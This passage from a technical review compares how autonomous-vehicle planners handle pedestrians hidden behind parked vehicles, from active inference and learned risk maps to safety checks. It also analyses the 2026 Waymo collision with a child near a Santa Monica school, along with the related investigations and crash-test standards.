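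None of these tests switched off the information term, which distinguishes active inference from an ordinary POMDP. Any planner that weighs possible futures would be expected to improve with a higher presence prior, as Schratter and colleagues found with theirs. A test without the information term would show whether the car still moved sideways to see behind the obstacle, and whether doing so prevented any collisions. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, expected the term to matter little once a conflict has begun, because a driver can then do little to reduce uncertainty. If the term matters for hidden pedestrians, it should do so as the car approaches the obstacle.

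### One rule and one learned policy

The rule-based planner in this comparison represents a much larger family. Chen and colleagues reasonably call it a common heuristic, but they tested only one setting. A lower speed would probably have prevented more collisions but taken longer. They did not test a speed limit calculated from the geometry, a phantom pedestrian or a reachable set. They acknowledge that their baselines are limited and plan to add more advanced ones.

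A planner that guaranteed safety in the worst case would stand still on this street. The pedestrians' top speeds range from 4 to 8 m/s (14 to 29 km/h), and their accelerations from 4 to 8 m/s². The earlier table of assumed pedestrian speeds gives no safe car speed even for the slowest of them.

The "pass rate" that Chen and colleagues report is the share of runs without a collision, so a car that stood still and never reached the obstacle would score perfectly. Time to pass is the only measure that could reveal this problem, but it covers successful runs and doesn't show how many cars failed to get through.

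The speeds also change what counts as good driving. Someone who has reached 6 m/s crosses a 2-metre-wide path in a third of a second, whereas a child walking at 5 km/h needs 1.4 seconds. A small change in the car's arrival time can therefore turn a collision into a near miss, which makes rushing past a better strategy than it would be on most streets. Slowing down also gives the car more time, because the pedestrian sets off only when the car reaches a given distance. A child chasing a ball would run out whether or not a car was within 15 metres.

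PPO-LSTM is a weak test of the claim about data-driven methods. It learned by trial and error in simulation, so its results are not evidence about networks that learn from recorded driving. Each of the five behaviours in the simulator puts a pedestrian behind the obstacle, so if the network trained on the same behaviours, it had enough examples. Its problem was settling on a single strategy. A different reward, a larger network, or training on the situations where it failed, as Luo and colleagues did with larger planners, might have prevented this. The comparison shows that one network trained in one way did worse than a planner that already contained a model of the pedestrian.

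That model also matched the test closely. The manoeuvres in Hypothesis Injection are a surge, a reversal and a freeze, and three of the five test behaviours are a pedestrian sprinting, turning back and stopping. The rule-based planner had no such list. A fairer test of the method would include behaviours its designers had not put into the planner, such as a second child following the first.

The active-inference planner does not learn from data. Its designers wrote the movement model, the preferences, the unusual manoeuvres and the presence prior by hand, so in a broad sense they also wrote rules. They compared a fixed speed rule with a detailed hand-written model of a pedestrian, and the detailed model did much better in the street it was written for.

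### A pedestrian in every run

All five behaviours involve a pedestrian, and Chen and colleagues report no runs with an empty space behind the obstacle. They therefore have no equivalent of the paired controls of Luo and colleagues, and can't show how often the planner slows when no one is there. Engström and colleagues' runs, by contrast, never contained a pedestrian. Together, the two teams showed that this kind of planner can avoid a pedestrian and can speed up again when there is none, but no one has tested both with the same settings.

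The experiments can't show which presence prior is best because every run includes a pedestrian. The true probability of a pedestrian is therefore 1, so a prior of 0.8 is slightly too low, and a higher prior should prevent more collisions. On a real street, where perhaps one van in 10,000 hides a child about to step out, a prior of 0.8 would make the car slow for almost every van. In the simulation, the planner took about 2.2 seconds longer with a prior of 0.8 than with a prior of zero, although it spent part of that time avoiding the pedestrian.

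Lowering the prior to a realistic value would create a different problem, because 100 equally weighted particles can't represent a prior between zero and 1%. At one in 10,000, the planner would usually start with no imagined pedestrians and drive like the car in the first row of the table, which had a collision rate of 75.0%. Engineers could use many more particles, or keep a few pedestrian particles with very small weights and stop the filter from dropping them. The planner's speed would then depend on how heavily it penalises a collision, as in the previous section's calculation.

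Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could set the prior, for instance by giving a hidden pedestrian a high probability when a bus stops at a crosswalk. The car would then be cautious beside that bus and drive normally past an ordinary parked van. In their experiments, however, they set the prior by hand and did not test such a model.

They also acknowledge that their planner offers no guarantee of the kind that reachable sets provide, although its model respects limits on how fast a pedestrian can move. All the tests took place in an idealised simulation, and only preliminary checks suggest that the planner can cope with noisy observations. They describe its driving as human-like but have not yet studied whether people find it comfortable and acceptable, or tested the planner in a physical car.

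## Combining learned components with explicit planning

Chen and colleagues compared a learned planner with hand-written ones, but many recent designs combine the two. These designs differ in which part is learned. A network can shorten the planner's search, estimate the risk in unseen areas, or propose the car's movements for a separate program to check. Some designs calculate the decision explicitly and use learning only to predict where a visible pedestrian will go.

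### A network that shortens the search

Online POMDP planners search a tree of possible futures while the car drives, which takes time. Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025), in *HyPlan*, kept the search and trained a network to judge where it can stop early. At each step, HyPlan does the following:

1. A trained prediction network forecasts the paths of the road users that the car observes.
2. A conventional path search, which avoids those forecasts, finds the car's own path and so the steering angle.
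3. A tree search chooses between accelerating, braking and holding speed. It is a modified version of IS-DESPOT, a relative of DESPOT that samples dangerous futures more often than they would occur.

For each belief in the tree, the search keeps an upper and a lower bound on the points the car can still earn. It stops exploring a branch once the two bounds are close. In HyPlan, the upper bound U comes from NavPPO, a network trained by reinforcement learning. HyPlan runs NavPPO several times with random parts switched off, and the more the answers vary, the lower the confidence φ, a number between 0 and 1. The lower bound mixes a pessimistic hand-written estimate L₀ with the network's own estimate:

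L = (1 − φ) × L₀ + φ × U

The gap between the bounds is (1 − φ)(U − L₀), where φ is the confidence. Suppose U is 100 points and L₀ is −50. If the confidence is 0.2, the gap is 120 points and the search continues, but if it is 0.9, the gap is 15 points and the search may stop.

Pfaffmann and colleagues tested HyPlan on CARLA-CTS2, a benchmark with about 23,000 simulated scenes of pedestrians crossing, half of them reserved for testing. The scenes fall into nine types drawn from a study of serious accidents in Germany, and in some of them a parked car hides the pedestrian.

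| Planner | Role of the network | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOTp | None | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| NavPPO | Drives alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| HyLEAR | Drives, after a planner helped to train it | 13.8% | 14.2% | 15.2 s | 41 ms |
| HyLEAP | Assists the search | 13.3% | 13.4% | 16.5 s | 226 ms |
| LEADER | Picks which pedestrian behaviours to sample | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
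| HyPlan | Assists the search and ends it early | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan crashed a third less often than the search without a network. Its crash rate was only 0.3 percentage points lower than LEADER's, which could easily be chance, though it had half as many near misses. It was the slowest to reach the goal, which Pfaffmann and colleagues attribute to more cautious driving. Some of its safety may therefore come from low speed, and a different kind of planner tuned to take 20 seconds to reach the goal might have done as well.

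HyPlan's search tree contained 16 beliefs on average, against 543 without the network, but planning time fell only from 245 to 150 milliseconds because running the network took 117 of those. At 8 m/s, the car travels 1.3 metres during one HyPlan step, 2.0 metres during a step of the search without the network, and 0.3 metres during a step of NavPPO alone.

The main weakness of this approach is that the network can be confident and wrong. Before using HyPlan, Pfaffmann and colleagues calibrate NavPPO by comparing its estimates with results on separate scenes and correcting its confidence. Without this step, the search stopped too early, and that version was the fastest and least safe they tried. A version with calibration but no early stopping was the safest and slowest. Near a parked van, a network that is overconfident that the road is empty could end the search before it reaches a scenario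 in which a child steps out.

HyPlan's forecasts also start from road users that the car has observed. Its published description gives no prior probability that people who have not appeared yet are present, and its results are averaged over all nine scene types. So the benchmark is good evidence that a network can reduce the computation the search needs, but weak evidence about hidden pedestrians.

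### A network that estimates the hidden risk

A network can also supply the quantity that an explicit planner lacks, an estimate of the danger in the unseen area. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, trained such a network. Like Luo and colleagues, they generated the scenes that recordings lack:

1. They placed imagined vehicles in the hidden stretches of lane, with random positions and speeds.
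2. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data in small steps, generated each vehicle's movements. At every step, a correction pushed the vehicle towards a close encounter but penalised it for leaving the road.
3. They divided the ground into half-metre squares. A square's risk score rises with the number of possible paths that cross it, and with the number that come close to the car's own path there at the same moment.
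4. The network learned to predict these scores at 20 points along the car's path, using only a map and the outline of the visible area.

The generated vehicles were more dangerous than imagined vehicles that held their speed, with an average time to collision of 24.5 seconds against 41.7. They also stayed on the road more often (92% against 81%).

On the road, the network produces its scores in 6.7 milliseconds. An explicit planner then chooses the speeds with the lowest total penalty. The penalty rises with sudden changes of speed, distance from the target, closeness to visible obstacles, and the risk score times the square of the speed. The last term slows the car where the network predicts danger.

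Jia and colleagues tested the planner in open loop on 100 recorded scenes in which a hidden road user interacts with the car. The planner controlled only the car's speed along the recorded path.

| Planner | Average lowest TTC | Time steps with less than 3 s to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden road users | 3.59 s | 16.3 |
| Predicts the paths of hidden vehicles | 4.32 s | 14.4 |
| Speed limit from simplified reachable sets | 4.37 s | 10.6 |
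| Risk map trained on recordings only | 4.91 s | 10.0 |
| Risk map trained with generated scenes | 7.72 s | 5.4 |

The generated scenes account for most of the gain. But a car that slows down will usually have a longer time to collision, and Jia and colleagues report neither travel times nor collision rates, so we can't tell from the table how much delay the extra margin caused. On their own risk score, the speed limit did better than the risk map (0.30 against 0.68, where lower is safer). They attribute this to its conservative speeds.

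A larger problem for pedestrians is that the method imagines only vehicles and places them only in lanes. The pavement behind a parked van has no lane, so this training doesn't teach a network to predict danger there. Engineers could add imagined pedestrians, but they would have to decide where to put them and how often. The scores also come from a generator that searches for close encounters, so they rank places by how bad an encounter could be, and a planner can't use them as the probability that somebody is there.

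An error in the score passes straight into the speed. In a simplified version of the cost, the car prefers 8 m/s, loses (8 − v)² points for driving at v, and loses another kRv² for the risk, where R is the network's score and k its weight. The best speed is then

v = 8 / (1 + kR)

The walking child in the earlier examples emerges 1 metre from the car's path. If kR is 1, the car drives at 4 m/s and hits the child at 1.4 m/s. If the network's score is ten times too low, the car drives at 7.3 m/s and hits the child at 5.2 m/s. The planner finds the optimum in both cases, and its calculation could not reveal the error in the score.

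### A check on what the network proposes

The design most often presented as safe lets a network drive and has a separate program override it when necessary. *Scenario-Optimization-Based Velocity Planning of Autonomous Vehicles for Interacting With Pedestrians* (Jekl, Dabčević and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to a crosswalk without traffic lights. A network trained by reinforcement learning proposes an acceleration. The separate program, called a supervisor, then applies the closest acceleration that respects the car's limits and keeps the car and pedestrian from both being within 2 metres of the crossing point at once. The supervisor also runs during training, so the network learns without causing collisions.

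The supervisor knows the pedestrian's position and speed but not their next acceleration. It therefore draws N possible accelerations from a model of pedestrians, fitted to drone recordings of a German crossing, and requires the rule to hold for all of them. The mathematics of random sampling gives the number needed:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/ν) + 1)

With ε = 0.05 and ν = 0.01, this comes to 225 samples. The supervisor's choice then breaks the rule for at most 5% of the accelerations the model could produce, with 99% confidence.

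In 100 simulated crossings, the car never hit the pedestrian. With 1,000 samples, it went before the pedestrian in 39 crossings, and the supervisor usually needed 10 to 20 milliseconds. In rare cases it took up to 55 milliseconds, just over the 50-millisecond time step. Jekl and colleagues could also change the network's behavior through its reward, and a different weight on the pedestrian's speed made the car give way almost every time.

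This certificate covers one pedestrian whose position and speed the car measures, and its reliability depends on the model of pedestrian acceleration. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the car has no measured position for them, so the supervisor ignores them and lets the network's acceleration through. The design also assumes that some safe acceleration always exists, which is false when a child emerges 1 metre from the path of a car travelling at 8 m/s.

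*OcclusionCBF* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) addresses situations in which a hidden obstacle becomes visible only after the robot has reached a state where no available control input can avoid it. Its filter tests a backup manoeuvre against everywhere that hidden obstacles could be, much as reachable-set planners do, and changes the robot's intended movement as little as possible. The safety guarantee holds for every hidden movement that the prediction covers. In simulations and on real robots, the filter completed more tasks than both reactive methods and other methods that allow for occlusion.

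### Certifying a probability

In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) replace the worst case with a tolerated probability of harm. Their check uses Ψ, the probability that the car hits no one for the next 10 seconds, given what it can observe. They estimated Ψ in advance by simulation. Starting from each combination of position and speed, a simulated car drove past a parked truck many times, holding its speed until a pedestrian came into view and then braking. The estimate is the share of these drives without a collision.

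The check then limits the acceleration a. If the target is a probability of 1 − ε, the car must satisfy

(change of Ψ per m/s) × a + (change of Ψ per metre) × v ≥ −η × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

where η is a constant, 0.2 in most of the experiments. When Ψ is below the target, the right-hand side is positive, so the car has to drive in a way that raises Ψ. For example, suppose the target is 0.95 and Ψ is 0.90. Each extra m/s lowers Ψ by 0.05 and each metre closer to the truck lowers it by 0.01. At 8 m/s, the rule becomes −0.05a − 0.08 ≥ 0.01, so the car has to brake at 1.8 m/s² or more. If the intended acceleration already satisfies the rule, the check leaves it alone.

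Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of staying safe never drops below the target if it starts above the target and the car can satisfy the rule at every step. The proof also assumes that Ψ is correct, which requires an accurate model of when and how pedestrians emerge.

The comparison of methods in the CARLA simulator used five combinations of starting distance and speed, with 50 drives each. The target was 0.90 or 0.95.

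| Method | Drives without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability check | 98–100% | 11–27 s |
| Brakes whenever there is any hidden risk | 98–100% | 23–55 s |
| Planner with reachable sets (OA-MPC) | 82–94% | 28–42 s |
| Learned driving network (TransFuser) | 52–80% | 8–34 s |

The probability check was as safe as the cautious controller and took about half to three-quarters as long. The reachable-set planner collided, despite its worst-case reasoning, because its guarantees require an accurate model of how the car accelerates and brakes, and its model was inaccurate. Wang and colleagues used TransFuser as published and suspect that the test street differed too much from its training scenes.

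However, the check supervised a cruise controller that holds a constant speed, not TransFuser. The experiment therefore shows that a check can make up for a planner that ignores hidden people, but it doesn't test the check's effect on a learned planner. The pedestrians all walked at 1 m/s, and the check's table came from the same kind of pedestrian as the test. Fifty drives are also few for targets like these, since one collision in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

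### Explicit uncertainty about a pedestrian who has just appeared

Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering*, built a car that brakes or steers around pedestrians whom its sensors detect late, and tested it on a track. The car uses no learned driving policy. One program plans a path down the lane by model-predictive control, repeatedly optimising the next few seconds. If the car's path and a pedestrian's predicted path collide, a faster program generates emergency manoeuvres, some braking and some steering within the lane, and the car takes the one with the least risk.

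The software uses learning only to predict the pedestrian's path. Until it has three observations of the pedestrian, it assumes a constant velocity. After that, it uses one of two trained networks, depending on how reliable the tracking looks. Tolksdorf and colleagues trained one of these networks on deliberately noisy data. With noisy input, its prediction error about one second ahead grew by 65%, compared with 461% for the other network.

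Risk here means expected severity. The software draws many possible positions for the pedestrian from the prediction and counts the share that would touch the car:

risk at one moment = severity × share of sampled positions that touch the car

Severity is roughly the car's kinetic energy multiplied by a weight for the part of the car that makes contact. The software multiplies severity by the chance of contact to get a score. For a 1,500 kg car with equal weights, a manoeuvre that leaves it at 10 m/s with a 30% chance of contact scores 22.5 kilojoules. One that leaves it at 5 m/s with a 60% chance scores 11.3, so the software selects the second, where a collision is likelier but gentler. The software adds up these scores over the whole manoeuvre.

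In the track tests by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the car drove at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) and a dummy on a moving board crossed at 1.67 m/s from behind an obstruction. When the obstruction was placed so that braking was the right response, the car avoided the dummy by braking in 64.7% of runs. When only steering could work, the car avoided it by steering in 88.2%. When the dummy passed just in front of the car without a collision, the car intervened needlessly half the time.

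They also tested braking and steering separately in a lane 3.5 metres wide. Braking worked more often than steering when the obstruction was 2 metres from the lane, and steering worked more often at 1.5 metres. At 1 metre, every attempt failed except one steering attempt. The stopping formula shows a similar trend. For a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of the lane, with the usual half-second delay and hard braking, the highest safe speeds at those three distances are about 19, 14.5 and 9.7 m/s. At 1 metre, the car was going too fast when the dummy appeared.

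Failed manoeuvres still had some benefit. Braking always reduced the impact speed, and steering always turned a frontal collision into one with the side of the car. In the accident data that Tolksdorf and colleagues cite, about half as many pedestrians are killed or seriously injured when they hit the side a metre behind the front.

The system cannot slow down as a precaution before an obstruction, because a human controls the speed until the software detects a pedestrian and predicts a collision. It accounts for uncertainty about where a detected pedestrian will go, but it cannot calculate the risk of hitting one it has not detected.

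Even for visible pedestrians, the software estimates risk only if the single most likely path leads to a collision. When Tolksdorf and colleagues removed this condition so that the software always calculated risk, it chose the right manoeuvre more often in simulation, especially when the pedestrian's path was very uncertain.

### Whether a check can make up for the network

In these examples, checking a learned planner's output makes it safe near parked vans only if the check accounts for the area the car cannot see. Suppose a network proposes 8 m/s past a van 1 metre away. A check that considers only visible people approves this speed, and when the walking child emerges, the car can only slow to 6.0 m/s before hitting the child. A check that allows for a hidden child would have held the car to 3.5 m/s, from which it can stop in time.

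The clearest experimental support comes from Nyberg and colleagues' simulation of a hill crest, where the simplest planner, a hand-written one, stopped for the hidden vehicle only when the check covered the unseen road. A direct test would run the same learned policy with a check that covers the unseen road and with one that doesn't, and have a hidden pedestrian enter its path. None of the experiments above does this.

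A check that considers only visible people can still be useful. It can catch a network that steers towards someone in plain view, which the results of Yang and Theodoridis suggest is a real danger. A network trained on scenes like those of Luo and colleagues might also slow for the van without the check. But if it doesn't, the check won't intervene until the child appears.

The check also needs an estimate of what is in the hidden area. If that estimate is learned, its errors carry over into the check. Suppose a check allows a collision risk of up to 5%, and a network estimates a 1% chance that somebody will step out from behind a bus when the true chance is 10%. The check approves a speed at which the car would hit anyone who stepped out, because it calculates the risk as 1% when the actual risk is twice the limit. The car's software would detect nothing unusual until a collision occurred.

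A check with fixed limits on pedestrian speed avoids this dependence but brings back the over-caution of worst-case planning. Engineers could compromise by setting a minimum level of caution by hand and letting the network only add to it, for instance near a school. A mistake by the network could then slow the car unnecessarily, but could not make it less careful than the minimum. The minimum is hard to choose, however. If it is high enough to protect a running child, the car crawls past every van, and the network has no useful caution left to add.

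### What the companies disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that drives the company's cars and a separate onboard layer that checks the model's planned paths before the car follows them. Within the model, one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a vision-language model handles unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Alongside its internal signals, the model produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which Waymo says make it possible to validate the car's plans.

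Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls the validation layer a "hard backstop" that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is partly AI and draws on reinforcement learning. It is therefore less like the fixed formulas of Jekl and colleagues than the word "validation" might suggest, and parts of it could share the weaknesses of a learned model.

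Neither post mentions hidden pedestrians or says whether the validation layer keeps track of unseen areas. A check on physical limits, visible objects and traffic laws would normally allow a car to pass a van at the speed limit. The box-truck scene in Waymo's 2022 paper shows that the company tests for hidden pedestrians, but outsiders can't tell which part of the system is supposed to handle them.

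In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the best models still hallucinate. He is describing rivals, and his argument concerns errors in general. Failing to detect a child hidden behind a van isn't a hallucination, and a system of separate parts can miss the child just as easily.

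Tesla is the best-known example of the approach that Waymo criticises. Nebot and Berrio Perez's outside account of Tesla's 2024 software doesn't make clear whether a separate program now checks the network's output, or how the cars treat unseen areas, so Tesla's current system can't be reliably placed among the designs above.

Mobileye divides the work further. A July 2025 post listed on its *Physical AI* page describes "compound AI", in which separate models handle sensing, planning and acting. In *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Schwiger (2026) reports that chief executive Amnon Shashua announced another layer on a January 2026 earnings call. This layer reasons about the wider context more slowly than the part that makes safety-critical decisions. Slower reasoning could help with hidden pedestrians, because a car approaching a school bus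 has several seconds to work out that children may be behind it.

Mobileye's better-documented protection is redundancy. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* explains that needless braking becomes about three times as likely if cameras, radar and lidar cover the same area and any one of them can trigger the brakes. Mobileye therefore combines a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, so that a failure requires at least two of them to go wrong. This protects against a sensor or network that misses a visible child, but a van blocks cameras and lidar, and usually radar too, so all three can miss a child behind it.

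Mobileye still lists RSS among its technologies. If its cars apply the rules as published, the RSS check covers hidden road users, but not a child who darts out.

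## Road tests, a real collision and the comparison with human drivers

Shortly before 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo Jaguar dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school on Pearl Street in Santa Monica, then turned left into 24th Street and drove north, empty. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras. A nine-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, moved towards its front, and quickly crossed the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban stopped ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

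The road was dry and the weather clear. The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

The girl came from the car's left and collided with the right side of its front, so she had already crossed most of its path. She was therefore in view for longer than the children in the earlier examples, who only had to reach the near edge of the path. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her.

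NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety, gave a somewhat different account five days after the crash in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It wrote that the SUV that hid the girl was double-parked, and that other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB's account is probably more reliable on where the vehicles stood, because it draws on video. The difference matters for rule-based planners because a speed limit for passing parked vehicles would not have applied beside cars waiting at a stop sign.

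### Two open investigations

The NTSB looks for the probable cause of a crash and can recommend changes but not order them, while NHTSA can force a recall. NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car in the collision "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around. It also plans to examine how Waymo's cars follow speed limits in and near school zones, and what that car did after the impact.

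During the investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars had driven through school zones, how it decides which speed limit applies there, and how its software detects children and groups of children. It also asked for video of the 30 seconds before each incident, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. The planned paths would be especially informative because they would show whether the software had already planned to slow down for the queue before the girl appeared. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

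The NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March 2026 does not determine the cause, and neither agency appears to have published a finding since. California's motor vehicle department and highway patrol also reviewed the crash with Waymo, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The preliminary report does not clear the car of reckless driving, although a local article, Newton's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, reports that the NTSB did.

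### The attentive human in Waymo's comparison

Waymo says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the company says a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, an adult's risk of serious or fatal injury is about 3% at 6 mph and 9% at 14 mph. The curve doesn't cover children, but a slower impact is better for them too.

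The human driver in this comparison is NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a computer model that Waymo presented in 2022. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, the model's reaction time varies. The simulated driver has expectations about what other road users will do, and its reaction time is measured from the moment something violates them. It responds quickly to a sudden violation, such as the car ahead braking hard, and more slowly to a gradual one. A second model then calculates how the driver brakes or swerves.

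NIEON models a driver who is never tired, drunk or distracted, and Waymo says that no such driver exists in the human population. It is a demanding benchmark when judged on reactions alone. Waymo compared it with its own software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. NIEON prevented 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software 75%. These percentages would fit 10 and 12 out of 16 crashes, so the difference may be only two cases.

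But the Chandler comparison began only once a conflict existed. An earlier Waymo study had found that the company's software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a vehicle turning across its path. Waymo left that kind of driving out of the comparison with NIEON, and it appears to have done the same for Santa Monica. If the modelled human is in the "same situation" when the girl emerges, they are already passing the queue at 17 mph.

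### Reaction or approach speed

By the earlier braking formula, a car that could just have stopped in the distance in which the Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph must have started at

√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

A speed 1.1 mph lower would have been enough to avoid the collision. This assumes that the slower car brakes equally hard from the same point on the road and that the girl crosses along the same line. It also assumes an impact speed of exactly 6 mph. Waymo says it was lower, in which case the reduction needed would be slightly smaller.

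The second assumption slightly understates how well the slower car would do, because that car would travel less far before its brakes took hold. With a half-second delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s², as in the earlier examples, Waymo's two speeds imply that the girl came into view about 7 metres ahead. A car could have stopped in that distance from 16.3 mph. Any delay from 0.2 to 1 second gives a speed between 16.1 and 16.5 mph.

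Assuming the modelled human brakes as hard as the car and hits the girl at 14 mph, the same method gives a reaction time of about 0.76 seconds after she emerges, roughly a quarter of a second longer than the car's. The next table shows the impact speeds calculated from these two delays for the car and the human at other approach speeds, with the girl again appearing 7 metres ahead.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, self-driving car | Impact speed, attentive human |
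|---|---|---|
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 23 mph | 25 mph |

The self-driving car's faster reaction makes up for about 3 mph of extra approach speed. At 20 mph, the car would have hit the girl as hard as an attentive human would have at 17 mph. An attentive human driving at 13 mph would not have hit her.

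Waymo's claim and its critics' objections can both be right. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, doesn't dispute that the car reacted quickly. But he argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route, avoiding the panic stop. He also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

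The comparison also depends on the choice of human driver. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos follow the speed limit while many people in school zones don't, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. The table supports this, since an attentive driver at the 25 mph limit would have hit the girl before the brakes took hold. The Waymo did far better than that driver would have, mostly because it was driving more slowly.

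Nobody knew beforehand which gap the girl would come through, or when, so the right speed was harder to pick then than it is in hindsight. If she had appeared 6 metres ahead instead of 7, the self-driving car could have stopped only from 14.7 mph or less. But if the queue was 35 metres long, passing it at 13 mph instead of 17 would have added only 1.4 seconds. A car that slows down like this beside every row of vehicles in a city loses a lot of time, but a queue outside a school at drop-off time is one of the places where a hidden child is most likely. This is the argument for giving a planner a presence prior that varies from place to place.

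It is less clear whether the car broke the speed limit. Newton infers that it was probably above 15 mph moments earlier, while still in the slower school zone. If the girl came into view 7 metres before the point of impact, the car was then about 5 metres past the end of that zone. It could have left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating at a gentle 1.2 m/s². Newton may be right, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. If the car did obey the limit, it was probably speeding up beside the queue when the girl stepped out.

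### A driver model that can look ahead

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly models when a person would react. ReD also models how the driver's beliefs change, how they handle uncertainty about other people's intentions, and which manoeuvre they choose. Waymo says ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict entirely. The Santa Monica comparison did not include this kind of analysis, and the announcement does not apply ReD to that crash.

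The research behind it is the active-inference model of Schumann and colleagues, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025 and then in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The simulated driver works in short time steps:

1. The driver judges distance and speed from how large another vehicle looks and how fast it grows, and can't notice growth below a certain threshold.
2. The driver imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle, with a bias towards those that follow traffic rules. If the vehicle starts breaking the rules, this bias weakens.
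3. The driver checks the current plan against those futures. Poor prospects add to a running total of surprise, and the driver makes a completely new plan only when the total reaches a threshold.
4. The new plan is the one with the lowest expected free energy, the score described earlier, among a limited number of candidates. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds.

In one simulation, the driver is following another car at 15 m/s when that car brakes hard. The driver needs 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 seconds for enough surprise to build up, and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, for a response time of 1.4 seconds.

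Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that drifts into the driver's lane. The journal version adds a third situation as a test, in which a car turns right at an intersection into the path of a driver who has the right of way. Without further tuning, the model's typical reaction times there were within about 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. Each version of that test had 26 participants.

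The model also reproduces human failures. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car test, most of the human drivers crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate fell to 51.6%. When they removed the build-up of surprise, so that it could make a new plan at every step, it avoided every collision in the harder intersection test. These limits make the model realistic, but a car that outperforms it has only been shown to do better than people in situations where people often crash.

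None of the three situations includes a pedestrian or anything that blocks the view. Schumann and colleagues also tested the model without its reward for gaining information, which made almost no difference in these situations. They report that the reward has a substantial effect when the driver's view is limited. In the earlier simulations by Engström and colleagues, the model's presence prior also affected whether it slowed for a parked bus.

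This sensitivity makes it hard to use ReD to judge an approach speed. A driver who expects children to run out in the middle of a block near a school has more reason to slow down than one who expects everyone to follow the traffic rules. Depending on the probability that engineers put into the model, the "careful and competent" driver could pass the queue on 24th Street at 17 mph or at 10. To choose that probability without circular reasoning, they would need data on how fast careful drivers pass school queues, but the published tests of the model measure only how people respond to a conflict. Waymo has made the research code available for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least test other values.

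### Official tests with a hidden child

Official safety tests for new cars include a hidden child, but they measure emergency braking. In Euro NCAP's test, a child dummy moves out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the car's front would hit it if the car did not brake. Testers repeat this at car speeds of up to 60 km/h. Under Euro NCAP's scoring before 2026, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h earned full points for avoiding the dummy and fewer points the faster it hit it. Above 40 km/h, the car had to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In 2026, Euro NCAP moved to a rating with four stages: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety.

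In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, a binding US standard that requires automatic emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks. One of its tests also uses a child dummy that comes out from behind parked vehicles at 5 km/h. A car travelling at 10 to 50 km/h in daylight must avoid any contact with the dummy. As issued, the standard gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. Their trade association challenged it in court in January 2025.

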